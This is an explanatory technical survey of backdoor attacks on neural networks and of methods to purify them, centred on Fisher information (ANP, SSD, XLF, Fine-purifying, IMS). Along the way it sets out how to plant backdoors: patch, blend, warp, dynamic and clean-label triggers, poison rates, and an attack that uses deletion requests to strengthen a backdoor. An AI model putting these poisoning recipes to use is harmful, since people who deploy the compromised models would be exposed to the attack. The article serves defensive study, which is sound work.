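# Removing backdoors from neural networks with Fisher information, and when the removal works

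## Backdoors, purification and Fisher information

A backdoor attack on a neural network trains it to handle ordinary inputs correctly but give an answer of the attacker's choosing whenever the input contains a hidden trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign, a faint pattern over a photograph or a particular word in a text. The threat exists largely because few users train networks from scratch. They download a trained network or pay someone else to train one, and tests on ordinary data do not reveal a well-made backdoor. In purification, the user tries to repair such a network by changing its weights with the help of a small set of trusted data, so that the trigger stops working but the network remains accurate on ordinary inputs.

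Researchers have developed many backdoor attacks and defences, and *BackdoorBench* (2024), a shared test bed, covers 20 attacks and 32 defences in 11,492 pairings. One group of purification methods relies on sensitivity, meaning how much a network's predictions or errors change when a weight changes slightly. Fisher information is a statistical measure of that sensitivity, and *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method based on it, called FIP.

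### Planting a backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, bird, frog and truck. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A classifier for it is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. For each image, the classifier outputs a probability for each class, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct class.

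Suppose the attacker picks 5,000 of the 50,000 training images at random, a poison rate of 10%. He pastes a 3×3 black-and-white pattern into the corner of each one and changes its label to "airplane". The network is then trained as usual on all 50,000 images. Patched frogs and patched trucks have little in common except the patch, so the patch is by far the easiest feature to associate with "airplane", and none of the other 45,000 images pairs it with a different label. The network therefore learns to classify ordinary images correctly and to label patched ones "airplane". In a patch attack at this poison rate, Karim and colleagues' network classified 92.96% of ordinary test images correctly and assigned 100% of the patched ones to the attacker's class. A network they trained on clean data classified 95.21% of ordinary test images correctly.

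The recipe comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They first tested it on handwritten digits, using one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger and trying all 90 combinations of source and target digit. The error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without the backdoor, so a user who tested the network on held-out clean data would not notice it. They then backdoored a traffic sign detector and photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it. The detector classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

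A poisoning rate of 10% is far higher than some backdoor attacks need. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports a success rate above 90% with only around 50 poisoned samples in a face recognition system with about 600,000 training images.

### Different triggers, different labels

The best-known attacks differ mainly in what they do to the image:

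- BadNets overwrites a small patch of pixels with a fixed pattern.
- Blend, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a whole second picture k (a Hello Kitty cartoon, or random noise) faintly into the image x, giving αk + (1 − α)x with a small α.
- WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, introduced, adds no pattern at all and instead bends every image slightly along one fixed, smooth warping field.
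- The input-aware or Dynamic attack, by Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, uses a second network to draw a separate trigger for each image.

In the first three attacks, the attacker chooses one pattern, picture or warp and applies it to every image they tamper with. This fixed trigger need not be visible. When Nguyen and Tran asked people to tell tampered images from genuine ones, the testers misjudged 28% of the images with WaNet and at most 7.7% with four older triggers. On CIFAR-10, WaNet's warp had a 99.55% attack success rate, and accuracy on clean images was 94.15%.

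In the Dynamic attack, the trigger depends on the input, and a pattern that makes the classifier label one frog an airplane is meant to have no effect on another frog. Nguyen and Tran achieved this by training the classifier to label images correctly when they carried another image's trigger. On CIFAR-10, the matching trigger succeeded 99.32% of the time, while the classifier still named the true class in 88.16% of cases with a mismatched one. This defeats defences that search for one small pattern that flips every image, because no such pattern exists. Defences that work on the weights are appealing partly because they don't need to reconstruct the trigger.

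The attackers also differ in what they know and control. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the network but can slip a few images into the training data, whereas in WaNet and the Dynamic attack, the attacker runs the whole training process and hands over the trained network.

Anyone who looked through the 5,000 poisoned images of the running example would find frogs and trucks labeled "airplane". In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) asked whether an attacker needs such wrong labels. Pasting the patch only onto real airplanes fails because the network can learn the label from the airplane itself and has little need for the patch. At 25% poisoning (presumably of the target class, since one class makes up only a tenth of CIFAR-10), the attack success rate passed 50% for just one class.

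They made the poisoned images hard to recognise before adding the patch. One method shifts the pixels, within a strict limit, in the direction that most raises the loss of a separately trained classifier. Another uses a generative model to move the image part of the way towards a different class. A person still sees an airplane, but the network can no longer easily classify the image from its contents, so the patch becomes an easier cue to learn. These are called clean-label attacks.

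SIG, which uses a sinusoidal stripe pattern, is also a clean-label attack. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) describes it as corrupting only samples of the target class, without changing their labels. Karim and colleagues classify SIG inconsistently, listing it among the label-changing attacks in their survey of earlier work and among the clean-label attacks in their experiments.

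### What the defender has

In purification research, the defender has the trained network and can read and change every weight. The defender also has a clean set, a small collection of correctly labelled images without the trigger, but does not know what the trigger looks like or which class the attacker chose. The defender also does not know whether the network has a backdoor, so purification must not damage a network that doesn't have one.

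The size of the clean set varies more between papers than their shared vocabulary suggests. Karim and colleagues allow a clean set 0.1 to 10% the size of the training data. An earlier paper by largely the same group, *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2023), gives a range of 1 to 10%. On CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images, or 50 per class. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, assume far more clean data in the setting they consider hardest, where the user deploys a downloaded model as it is. In that setting, the defender has access to a clean version of the model's original training data. A method that works well with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images may do badly with 500.

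Because the defender doesn't know the trigger, he cannot measure whether the repair worked. Only the researcher who planted the backdoor can test that. The defender has to choose every setting of the method, including when to stop, from accuracy on clean images alone.

### Scoring a repair

That researcher reports two numbers. Clean accuracy (ACC) is the percentage of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of triggered test images that receive the attacker's answer. Turner and colleagues write the second one as a conditional probability:

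ASR = Pr( network's answer on x with trigger = target | true class of x ≠ target )

The condition excludes images that already belong to the target class. In the running example, it removes the 1,000 airplanes in the test set and keeps the other 9,000 images. Without it, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 10% because it correctly recognises airplanes with a patch on them.

A successful purification brings ASR close to zero and leaves ACC about where it was. Judging a purification requires both numbers, because the untreated network already has excellent ACC, and a network that guesses at random would lower ASR from 100% to 10% but also have an ACC of only 10%.

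A less obvious cheat is to stop the backdoored network from ever answering "airplane", the attack's target class. Its ASR drops to zero, and its ACC on CIFAR-10 falls from about 93% to about 84% because it now gets every real airplane wrong. A reader would notice that loss, but on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the same trick lowers ACC by at most 0.1 percentage points, too little to distinguish from noise. ASR also doesn't measure whether the repaired network recovers the true label, which Karim and colleagues define as the goal. If the network classifies a patched frog as a deer, that still counts as a success for the defence.

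### Slopes and curvature

The sensitivity-based methods use some calculus. Let θ be the list of the network's N weights, and let p(y|x) be the probability that the network assigns to label y on image x. The loss on one labelled image is −log p(y|x), which is zero when the network assigns probability 1 to the given label and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. L(θ) is the average loss over a data set.

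The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is the list of N slopes ∂L/∂θᵢ. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises when one weight increases a little and the others stay put. Training takes many small steps against the gradient, and near the end the slopes are close to zero. Curvature is what remains. The Hessian H is the N×N table of second derivatives, with ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ in row i and column j, and for a small change δ in the weights

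L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

At a minimum the middle term disappears, and the Hessian alone determines how fast the loss rises as the weights move away.

Any Hessian has N perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the curvature in the sharpest direction, where a step of length ε raises the loss by ½λ_max·ε². The trace, Tr(H), is the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. It describes the typical direction, because a step of length ε in a random direction raises the loss by ½ε²·Tr(H)/N on average.

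With two weights a and b and a loss L = ½(100a² + b²), for example, the eigenvalues of H are 100 and 1 and the trace is 101. Moving a from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss, while moving b by the same amount adds only 0.005. A minimum is sharp when λ_max or Tr(H) is large and flat when they are small, and Karim and colleagues use both to measure sharpness. Both values depend on the data over which L is averaged, so the choice of data matters when a network has learned from clean and poisoned images together.

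Computing them is difficult. A ResNet-18, a common network in these experiments, has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian has more than 10¹⁴ entries, and nobody writes it out in full. Fisher information provides something similar with less computation.

### Fisher information

Take an image x and let the network choose the label, by drawing y at random from its own ten probabilities. Compute g, the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the weights, which is a list of N numbers. Multiply g by itself as an outer product to get ggᵀ, the N×N table whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢgⱼ. The Fisher information matrix is the average of this table over the draws of y and over the images:

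F(θ) = average over x of E[ggᵀ], where g = ∇ log p(y|x) and y comes from the network's own probabilities

*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) uses a sum over the images instead of the average in this formula, which changes only the scale.

The i-th entry on the diagonal is E[gᵢ²]. If it is large, a small change in weight i shifts the predicted probabilities a lot, while if it is zero, such a change has no first-order effect on the predictions for these images. For a small change δ in all the weights, ½δᵀFδ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

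The trace follows in a line. The diagonal of ggᵀ holds g₁², g₂² and so on up to the last weight, and these add up to the squared length of g. Therefore

Tr(F) = E[g₁² + g₂² + … ] = E[‖g‖²]

which is the mean squared gradient norm. This is why the Fisher trace is practical: ordinary training software already produces g, and no N×N table ever has to exist in memory.

The connection with the Hessian comes from the fact that probabilities sum to one. Differentiating log p twice gives

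∇² log p = (∇²p)/p − ggᵀ

When we average over labels drawn from p, the first term on the right becomes the sum of ∇²p over all labels. This sum is zero because the probabilities add up to 1, and the second derivative of a constant is zero. This leaves F = E[−∇² log p], so the Fisher matrix is the Hessian that the loss would have if the labels in the data were drawn from the network's own probabilities.

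Real labels do not exactly follow the network's predicted probabilities, and how well F approximates the Hessian H depends on the size of the mismatch. For the usual classifier, which converts ten raw scores into probabilities, F equals H without the term for the curvature of the scores. Kunstner and colleagues bound this missing term by a quantity that shrinks as the network fits the data better. For a single image, the relevant error is 2(1 − p(y|x)), twice the probability that the network gives to wrong labels. F therefore approximates H well on data the network classifies correctly and with confidence, and equals H when the fit is perfect. There is no such guarantee where the network is often wrong.

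The trace of F is always at least as large as its largest eigenvalue, because F is an average of outer products of gradients and so has no negative eigenvalues. A network's Hessian H can have negative eigenvalues, in which case Tr(H) may be smaller than λ_max and is not a reliable upper bound on sharpness.

### The empirical Fisher

As a shortcut, much of the machine learning literature uses the label that comes with the image in the data set instead of drawing y from the network's probabilities. The result is the empirical Fisher. The formulas for its diagonal and trace are the same, but the gradients are computed with the given labels. The FIP method's formula takes its labels from the data, so it uses the empirical Fisher.

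The name misleads, as Kunstner and colleagues point out. The empirical Fisher is not an estimate of the Fisher matrix by sampling, because the samples come from the wrong distribution. The two agree when the network's probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels, and the three researchers think the conditions for this are unlikely to hold in practice. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already described it as considerably less useful for capturing curvature. (Statisticians, to add to the confusion, often use "empirical Fisher" for what machine learning researchers call the Fisher.)

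A model with a single weight shows the size of the gap. Let it predict a yes-or-no label from one number x, with

p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx))

as the probability of label 1. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to w is (y − p)x, where y is 1 or 0. The model itself would draw label 1 with probability p and label 0 with probability 1 − p, so the Fisher information, here a single number, is

F = p(1 − p)²x² + (1 − p)p²x² = p(1 − p)x²

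The second derivative of the loss is also p(1 − p)x², whichever label the data contain, so in this model the Fisher information and the Hessian agree exactly. The empirical Fisher is (y − p)²x², which very much depends on the label. For x = 2:

| Probability of label 1 | Fisher (and Hessian) | Empirical Fisher if the label is 1 | Empirical Fisher if the label is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
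| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 3.24 |
| 0.99 | 0.0396 | 0.0004 | 3.92 |

If label 1 occurred in 90% of such cases, the middle row would average 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 3.24 = 0.36, the true value. But a trained network usually predicts the given labels with high confidence. For those labels, the empirical Fisher is too small by a factor of 9 at p = 0.9 and 99 at p = 0.99. For confident mistakes, it is too large by the same factors. In a clean set of 500 images, five bad mistakes can outweigh the other 495 images combined. A method that ranks weights by the empirical diagonal may then rank them by how much they contribute to a few errors.

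### Would more training on clean images be enough?

The simplest purification method is vanilla fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the clean set in the hope that the network will stop responding to the trigger, but it is not obvious that this will work.

Suppose the one-weight model has a second weight v, attached to a patch detector z that equals 1 when the patch is present and 0 otherwise. The model's score becomes wx + vz, and a large v is the backdoor. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to v is (y − p)z, which is 0 on every clean image because z is 0. Fine-tuning on clean data therefore never changes v, unless the optimiser also shrinks all weights a little at every step. The Fisher information of v on clean data is also zero.

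In real networks, the weights that detect the patch also help to detect wings and wheels. Training on clean images changes these weights and disrupts the network's response to the trigger, and the data contains no poisoned images to restore it. Sha and colleagues argue that this forgetting is often enough to remove the backdoor if the defender picks a suitable learning rate (the size of the training steps). Their method alternates between large steps, which make the network forget the trigger, and small steps, which preserve its accuracy.

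However, fine-tuning may hardly change a network that already classifies the clean images well, because its errors y − p on them are small, and so are the gradients. Larger steps do change it, but a few hundred images only weakly constrain millions of weights, so clean accuracy may suffer.

Which layers the defender trains also matters. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored detector of American traffic signs and retrained its final layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs, as a user might when adapting it to a new country. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. A control network, derived from an American detector without a backdoor, scored 72.7% on ordinary signs and 70.2% on those with the trigger. The neurons that responded to the trigger in the American network still did so in the Swedish one, because they were in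 earlier layers that the retraining did not change.

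## Finding the weights that carry the trigger and switching them off

Fine-tuning on clean images changes weights throughout the layers it trains, but the neurons that respond to the trigger may still do so afterward. If only a small part of the network carries the backdoor, the defender could disable it and leave the rest unchanged. That part is hard to find because a weight that affects only the response to the trigger has no visible effect on clean images, and a network without a backdoor also has many weights that hardly matter. Adversarial Neuron Pruning, Selective Synaptic Dampening and Fine-purifying each use a different measure of sensitivity to tell these two kinds of weights apart.

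### Provoking the backdoor without the trigger

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) grew out of an experiment in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021). The experiment compared three ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10: one without a backdoor, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with the input-aware backdoor. In each network, Wu and Wang multiplied every neuron's incoming weights by 1 + δ and its bias (a constant that the neuron adds to its input) by 1 + ξ. They searched for the values of each neuron's δ and ξ, between −ε and ε, that most raised the loss on clean images. At the same ε, the backdoored networks made more errors than the healthy one. They also assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's class, although none of the images carried a trigger.

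Wu and Wang explain this by assuming that a neuron that detects the trigger is dormant on ordinary images, with an output close to zero. Suppose such a neuron has a bias of 0.2 and receives −0.3 from the previous layer for an ordinary image of a frog. The total is −0.1, so the neuron, which passes on only positive values, outputs zero. With ε = 0.4, multiplying the weights by 0.6 and the bias by 1.4 gives −0.18 + 0.28 = 0.10, and the neuron fires as if the patch were there. ANP activates the neuron by changing the network instead of the image, as an attacker would, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target class.

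To remove such neurons, ANP gives each one a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its incoming weights, and looks for the masks that solve

min over m of [ α·L(m⊙w, b) + (1 − α)·max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)⊙w, (1 + ξ)⊙b) ]

Here L is the loss on the clean set, w and b are the weights and biases, and ⊙ multiplies all of a neuron's weights by a number specific to that neuron. The first term keeps the masked network accurate, and the second keeps it accurate under perturbation. With a mask of 1 and ε = 0.4, a perturbation can scale a neuron's weights up to 1.4 times their original size, while with a mask of 0 it can reach only 0.4 times. Masking a dormant neuron therefore lowers the second term and barely raises the first. Masking a neuron that recognises wings does raise the first term, because the network gets worse at classifying clean images of airplanes.

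All masks start at 1. In each of 2,000 iterations, the algorithm draws random perturbations, moves them one step to raise the loss, and then moves the masks one step to lower the whole objective. (Batch normalisation, which rescales a neuron's output, would cancel some of these perturbations, so in networks that use it ANP perturbs the normalisation's own scale and shift.) Finally, ANP sets the incoming weights of every neuron with a mask below 0.2 to zero and leaves the others unchanged, with no fine-tuning afterwards. Wu and Wang say the method needs little data because it has few masks, one for each of the 4,810 neurons in a ResNet-18.

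They tested it with 500 clean images, α = 0.2 and ε = 0.4. Averaged over six attacks on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Treatment | ACC (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0 | 97.6 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 90.5 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 87.0 | 3.0 |
| Fine-pruning | 92.0 | 21.3 |
| ANP | 92.5 | 1.2 |

Fine-pruning, an older method, removes only neurons in the last convolutional layer, choosing those least active on clean images, and then fine-tunes the network. Against Blend, it left an ASR of 65.39%, while ANP left 0.46%. So inactivity on clean images, at least in that layer, is a poor guide to where the backdoor is.

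Some experiments suggest that a backdoor can be concentrated in a small fraction of a network's neurons. ANP removed 233 neurons from the network with the Blend backdoor, just under 5% of the total. In a small four-layer network for handwritten digits, pruning two neurons in the second layer reduced ASR to 0.43% and left ACC at 99.04%. Pruning 150 neurons in the same network's fully connected layer left ASR at 4.42% and reduced ACC to 92.48%.

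But a neuron can be sensitive to perturbation without belonging to the backdoor, since the healthy network also made errors when Wu and Wang perturbed it. In another test on Blend, they kept ε at 0.4 but used ten perturbation steps instead of one, which finds more damaging perturbations. ANP then pruned more neurons (296), yet ASR rose to 31.34%. They argue that such a strong perturbation makes too many neurons sensitive for ANP to pick out the right ones. With ε = 0.1, ten steps worked better than one, and ASR was 0.90% rather than 65.19%.

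A defender who cannot measure ASR would not see any of this from clean accuracy, which was above 92% in all four cases. Wu and Wang suggest that defenders plant a known backdoor, such as BadNets, in a network of their own and use it to choose the settings. They found that the same settings worked across the attacks they tested, though a different architecture, MobileNet-V2, needed a smaller ε.

### Comparing poisoned samples with the rest

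A defender who has some poisoned samples can use a more direct comparison. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) was first developed for privacy, for companies that must make a trained network forget certain people's data without retraining it. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, assume that a large network stores information specific to a few samples in weights that matter little for the others. They measure a weight's importance by its diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix.

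The simplest rule would set every weight with a nonzero Fisher entry on the samples to be forgotten to zero. That would ruin the network, because nearly all weights matter a little for nearly all images. SSD therefore computes the diagonal twice, once on the samples to be forgotten (Fᵢ^forget for weight i) and once on all the training data (Fᵢ^all), and compares the two:

if Fᵢ^forget > α·Fᵢ^all, replace θᵢ with βθᵢ, where β = min(λ·Fᵢ^all / Fᵢ^forget, 1)

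Otherwise, SSD leaves the weight unchanged. The threshold α decides how specialised a weight must be before SSD changes it, and λ sets how strongly SSD shrinks it. This α is unrelated to the α in ANP. For their ResNet-18 experiments on the CIFAR datasets, Foster and colleagues used α = 10 and λ = 1.

Take two weights, both equal to 1.2, and let the poisoned images be the ones to forget. The numbers are invented:

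| | Fisher entry, poisoned images | Fisher entry, all images | Ratio | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight A | 0.030 | 0.020 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Weight B | 0.040 | 0.001 | 40 | 0.03 |

Weight A matters more than B across all the images, but it matters only slightly more to the poisoned images than to the rest, so SSD leaves it unchanged. Weight B exceeds the threshold, so SSD multiplies it by 1/40. With α = 50, which the group used for a dataset of faces, B would also have stayed at 1.2.

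The poison rate limits how large the ratio can be. If a share r of the training data is poisoned, a weight's Fisher entry on all the data is (1 − r) times its entry on clean images plus r times its entry on poisoned ones. The ratio is therefore at most 1/r, even for a weight that has no effect on clean images, provided the samples to be forgotten are typical of the poison. The limit is 100 at a poison rate of 1%, but 10 at the running example's rate of 10%, where SSD with α = 10 would not change any weights. A defender who suspects heavy poisoning needs a lower α, or a Fisher diagonal from a trusted clean set as the denominator.

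Foster and colleagues tested SSD only on privacy tasks. When they made a ResNet-18 forget the "rocket" class of CIFAR-100, the method changed 1.7% of the weights. Accuracy on rockets fell from 80.90% to zero, and accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.27% to 74.54%. Forgetting a class is easier than removing a backdoor in one respect, because the network doesn't have to classify the forgotten images correctly afterwards.

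### When the defender has found only part of the poison

In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) applied SSD to backdoors in a setting that Goel and colleagues had proposed the same year. In this setting, the defender has the training data and has identified some of the poisoned samples, but the rest are still hidden among the clean ones.

In this setting, training a new network from scratch or fine-tuning on the remaining data doesn't work, because the hidden samples plant the backdoor again. SSD avoids this problem because it uses those data only to compute the Fisher diagonal, not to train. At poison rates of 0.2 to 2%, the hidden samples also have little influence on the diagonal, which is averaged over all the remaining data.

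The known poisoned samples give the defender a way to check the repair, which a clean set does not. A backdoored network gives these images the attacker's label, so accuracy measured against that label starts high and drops when the trigger stops working. Schoepf and colleagues lower the threshold α step by step until this accuracy falls below 20% of its starting value. They do not aim for zero because about a tenth of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images really belong to the attacker's class, and the repaired network should still be able to recognize them.

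They also changed the measure of importance. They hypothesized that SSD damages the network when it underestimates how much a weight matters for the ordinary data. A near-zero denominator produces a huge ratio, and SSD then shrinks a weight that the network needs. SSD's use of the empirical Fisher, which is too small on confident correct predictions, may add to this. The replacement, XLF, does not use labels. It takes the length of the network's output vector, differentiates it with respect to each weight and averages the absolute value over the images.

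The tests used ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a wider network on CIFAR-100, with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images. The defender knew between 10 and 100% of the poisoned images. The trigger was a small pattern of white pixels. Instead of ASR, Schoepf and colleagues report a stricter measure, the share of triggered images that the network classifies correctly, relative to a network trained without poison.

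| Method | Triggered images healed (%) | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 18.24 | 0 |
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.68 | +0.04 |
| SSD, settings from Goel and colleagues | 83.41 | −5.68 |
| SSD with the stopping rule | 87.52 | −3.76 |
| XLF with the stopping rule | 93.72 | −1.41 |

Comparing poisoned and ordinary data is clearly useful, but XLF, the best method that does this, does not use Fisher information. XLF also healed 68.01% of triggered images when the defender knew just one poisoned sample, while SSD healed none. A single image is often enough to locate much of the backdoor, which is good evidence that the trigger relies on its own weights, at least when the trigger is a patch.

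A sinusoidal stripe pattern was harder to remove than the patch. On a different type of network, a vision transformer trained on ten ImageNet classes, XLF healed 97.28% of images with the patch but 80.78% of those with the stripes. SSD healed 85.99% and 28.75%. Moving the patch to a random corner of each image did not lower XLF's rate, which was 97.67%. Schoepf and colleagues suspect that a pattern spread over the whole image is more entangled with the image's own features than a patch in any position.

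### Resetting weights to their earlier values

Shrinking a suspicious weight towards zero is somewhat arbitrary, since zero may never have been a sensible value for it. If the defender has a copy of the network from before the attack, an obvious alternative is to restore the weight's old value.

*Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (Balordi, Stella and colleagues, 2025) does this for federated learning, where several parties train one network together without sharing their data. Its score is the square of a ratio much like the one in SSD, with the diagonal of the Hessian in place of the Fisher diagonal. In each layer, the method resets the highest-scoring weights to their values from before training, until these weights account for a chosen share of the layer's total score. In the backdoor test, one party had poisoned its handwritten digits. The reset lowered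 ASR from 99.99% to 10.14%, but the network classified only 57.41% of triggered images correctly, with a standard deviation of 21 points over 20 runs. A network retrained without the malicious party's data classified 99.14% of them correctly.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the scheme relies on every party to compute the Hessian entries for its own data honestly, and in this test one of the parties is the attacker. Second, a successful repair may be partly due to the retraining that follows, not just the choice of weights. Balordi and colleagues ran a control that the other studies here lack, in which they reset the same number of weights in each layer at random. Without further training, resetting the weights chosen by their score made the network forget a party's data better than the random resets did when the parties held different kinds of data. After one epoch of retraining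 the reset weights on CIFAR-10, the random resets worked nearly as well. This experiment tested forgetting ordinary data, so it doesn't settle whether the same is true for triggers.

*Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (2023) introduces Fine-purifying, a method for removing backdoors from language models fine-tuned from a public pre-trained model. The defender can download the original model and compare it with the suspect one to see how far each weight moved. The method aims to classify each weight (a "dimension" in the paper) as clean or poisonous, then keep the fine-tuned values of the clean weights and return the poisonous ones to their pre-trained values.

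Ordinary fine-tuning also moves some weights a long way, so a large movement alone is not suspicious. Diffusion theory predicts how far weights move by treating training on small random batches as a random walk, in which the gradients give each weight a series of random pushes. Weights with high curvature receive larger pushes, because the Fisher diagonal links gradient size to curvature. The expected squared change δᵢ² of weight i over fine-tuning is therefore proportional to Hᵢ, its curvature on the fine-tuning data.

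If the attacker fine-tuned on poisoned data, Hᵢ includes the curvature due to the trigger. The defender can estimate curvature only on clean data, so the estimate lacks that part. A weight is therefore suspicious if it moved much further than expected from its curvature on clean data. Fine-purifying measures this with an indicator, rᵢ. According to the theory, rᵢ follows one Gamma distribution (a skewed bell curve over positive numbers) for clean weights and another for poisonous ones. Comparing rᵢ with the two distributions gives a probability pᵢ that the weight is clean.

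The purified weight is the one with the smallest expected squared distance from its unknown correct value, and the solution to that problem is the average of the two candidates:

wᵢ^purified = pᵢ·wᵢ^fine-tuned + (1 − pᵢ)·wᵢ^pre-trained

If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.80, its new value is 0.53 when its probability of being clean is 0.1, and 0.77 when that probability is 0.9. The weight returns to about 0.50 only when it is almost certainly not clean.

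The theory assumes that the Hessian is diagonal, meaning that the weights do not interact, which is certainly false for a real network, though the approximation may be good enough to rank them. The other assumption is about the supply chain. If the attacker planted the backdoor in the pre-trained model itself, going back to the pre-trained values brings the defender no closer to a clean network. (Other purification methods for language models come in a later section.)

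### Forgetting that strengthens a backdoor

SSD and similar methods remove what is specific to a chosen set of samples, so the outcome depends on who chooses them. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025) studied an attacker who contributes training data and later asks the network's owner to delete some of it, as privacy law allows. The images in the deletion request are clean, so checking them for triggers finds nothing.

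The backdoor is weak at first because some triggered images in the training data come from other classes and have their true labels. These images teach the network to link the trigger with those classes too, which masks its link with the attacker's class. When the owner makes the network forget clean images from those classes, the competing links weaken and the link with the attacker's class remains.

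On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate rose from 28.3% to 92.7% after the owner used Fisher Forgetting for the deletion. This older method adds noise to weights according to their Fisher information. The other four methods that Arazzi and colleagues tried raised the rate to between 78.2% and 88.5%. Fisher Forgetting had still succeeded by the usual measures, since accuracy on the images to be forgotten fell from 78.8% to zero, while accuracy on the others fell only from 70.8% to 70.2%.

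These networks were much less accurate than the usual 93 to 95% on CIFAR-10. Their ASR before the deletion is also uncertain, because another experiment in the same paper puts it at 39.1%. It is also odd that Fisher Forgetting was harmless here, because in tests by Foster and colleagues it left the network with only 12.74% accuracy on the remaining CIFAR-10 images. The two groups probably used very different settings. Arazzi and colleagues also did not test SSD, which shrinks selected weights and adds no noise. Still, the ASR increased with all five methods and on all four datasets, and a jump from either 28 or 39% to more than 90% is hard to attribute to chance.

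The case shows that a low ASR can result from two learned responses that cancel each other out, and that removing one may let the other take effect. It does not show that purification with a trusted clean set is unsafe, since there the defender decides what to remove. Purifying the network before the deletion helped somewhat. I-BAU, which looks for small input changes that the network is too sensitive to and trains the network to ignore them, limited the later ASR on CIFAR-10 to 59.4%.

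### Do backdoors have neurons of their own?

All these methods work best if the backdoor and the ordinary task use different parts of the network. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) builds this assumption into a method, which makes the assumption testable. The method, Invertible Masking using Selection (IMS), learns two masks at once over the network's channels (groups of neurons that detect the same feature at different places in the image). One mask should remove the backdoor and preserve the ordinary task. Its inverse should leave a network that still responds to the trigger but can no longer classify clean images.

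Since the defender doesn't have the trigger, IMS makes substitutes. For each clean image, it searches for a change that makes the full network and the network under the inverse mask give the same wrong answer. The inverse mask removes the channels that matter for ordinary classification, so the search tends to find changes that act through the backdoor. IMS then adjusts the masks until the network under the main mask classifies the changed images correctly, and repeats the process. In most cases, more of the changed images were classified as the attacker's class than chance would predict, and ASR after the repair was lower when the share of such images was higher.

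However, the two masks divide only a small number of channels between them. IMS selects these channels and keeps all the others in both networks. Dunnett and colleagues consider a complete division too restrictive, because it would have to produce two working networks without emptying any layer. In their design, the backdoor therefore has some channels of its own but otherwise depends on a large shared part of the network.

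They ran IMS, ANP and eight other methods on 288 combinations of attack, architecture, dataset and poison rate. The table gives median results for ANP, IMS and FT-SAM, a fine-tuning method explained in a later section. The accuracy reduction is the share of clean accuracy lost in the repair.

| Clean images per class | ANP: ASR / accuracy reduction (%) | IMS: ASR / accuracy reduction (%) | FT-SAM: ASR / accuracy reduction (%) |
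|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.4 / 0.0 | 5.6 / 17.3 | 4.6 / 19.0 |
| 10 | 25.2 / 0.0 | 4.7 / 9.8 | 4.8 / 3.6 |
| 100 | 16.7 / 0.0 | 4.2 / 6.5 | 3.3 / 0.0 |

ANP does far worse here than in its original tests, even with 100 images per class, twice as many as Wu and Wang used on CIFAR-10. Its median accuracy loss is zero, so it probably prunes too little in many of these networks. The new tests cover four architectures and three datasets, and settings that suit a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 may not work as well on the others.

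IMS removes more of the backdoor but also more of the network's ability. Dunnett and colleagues call the extra loss compared with other pruning methods marginal, which is hard to reconcile with 17.3% against zero. If the backdoor's channels did nothing else, removing them would cause no loss. Part of the loss may come from choosing the wrong channels, especially with two images per class, but IMS still loses 6.5% with 100 per class, while FT-SAM loses nothing. With that much clean data, adjusting the shared weights seems to work better than removing channels.

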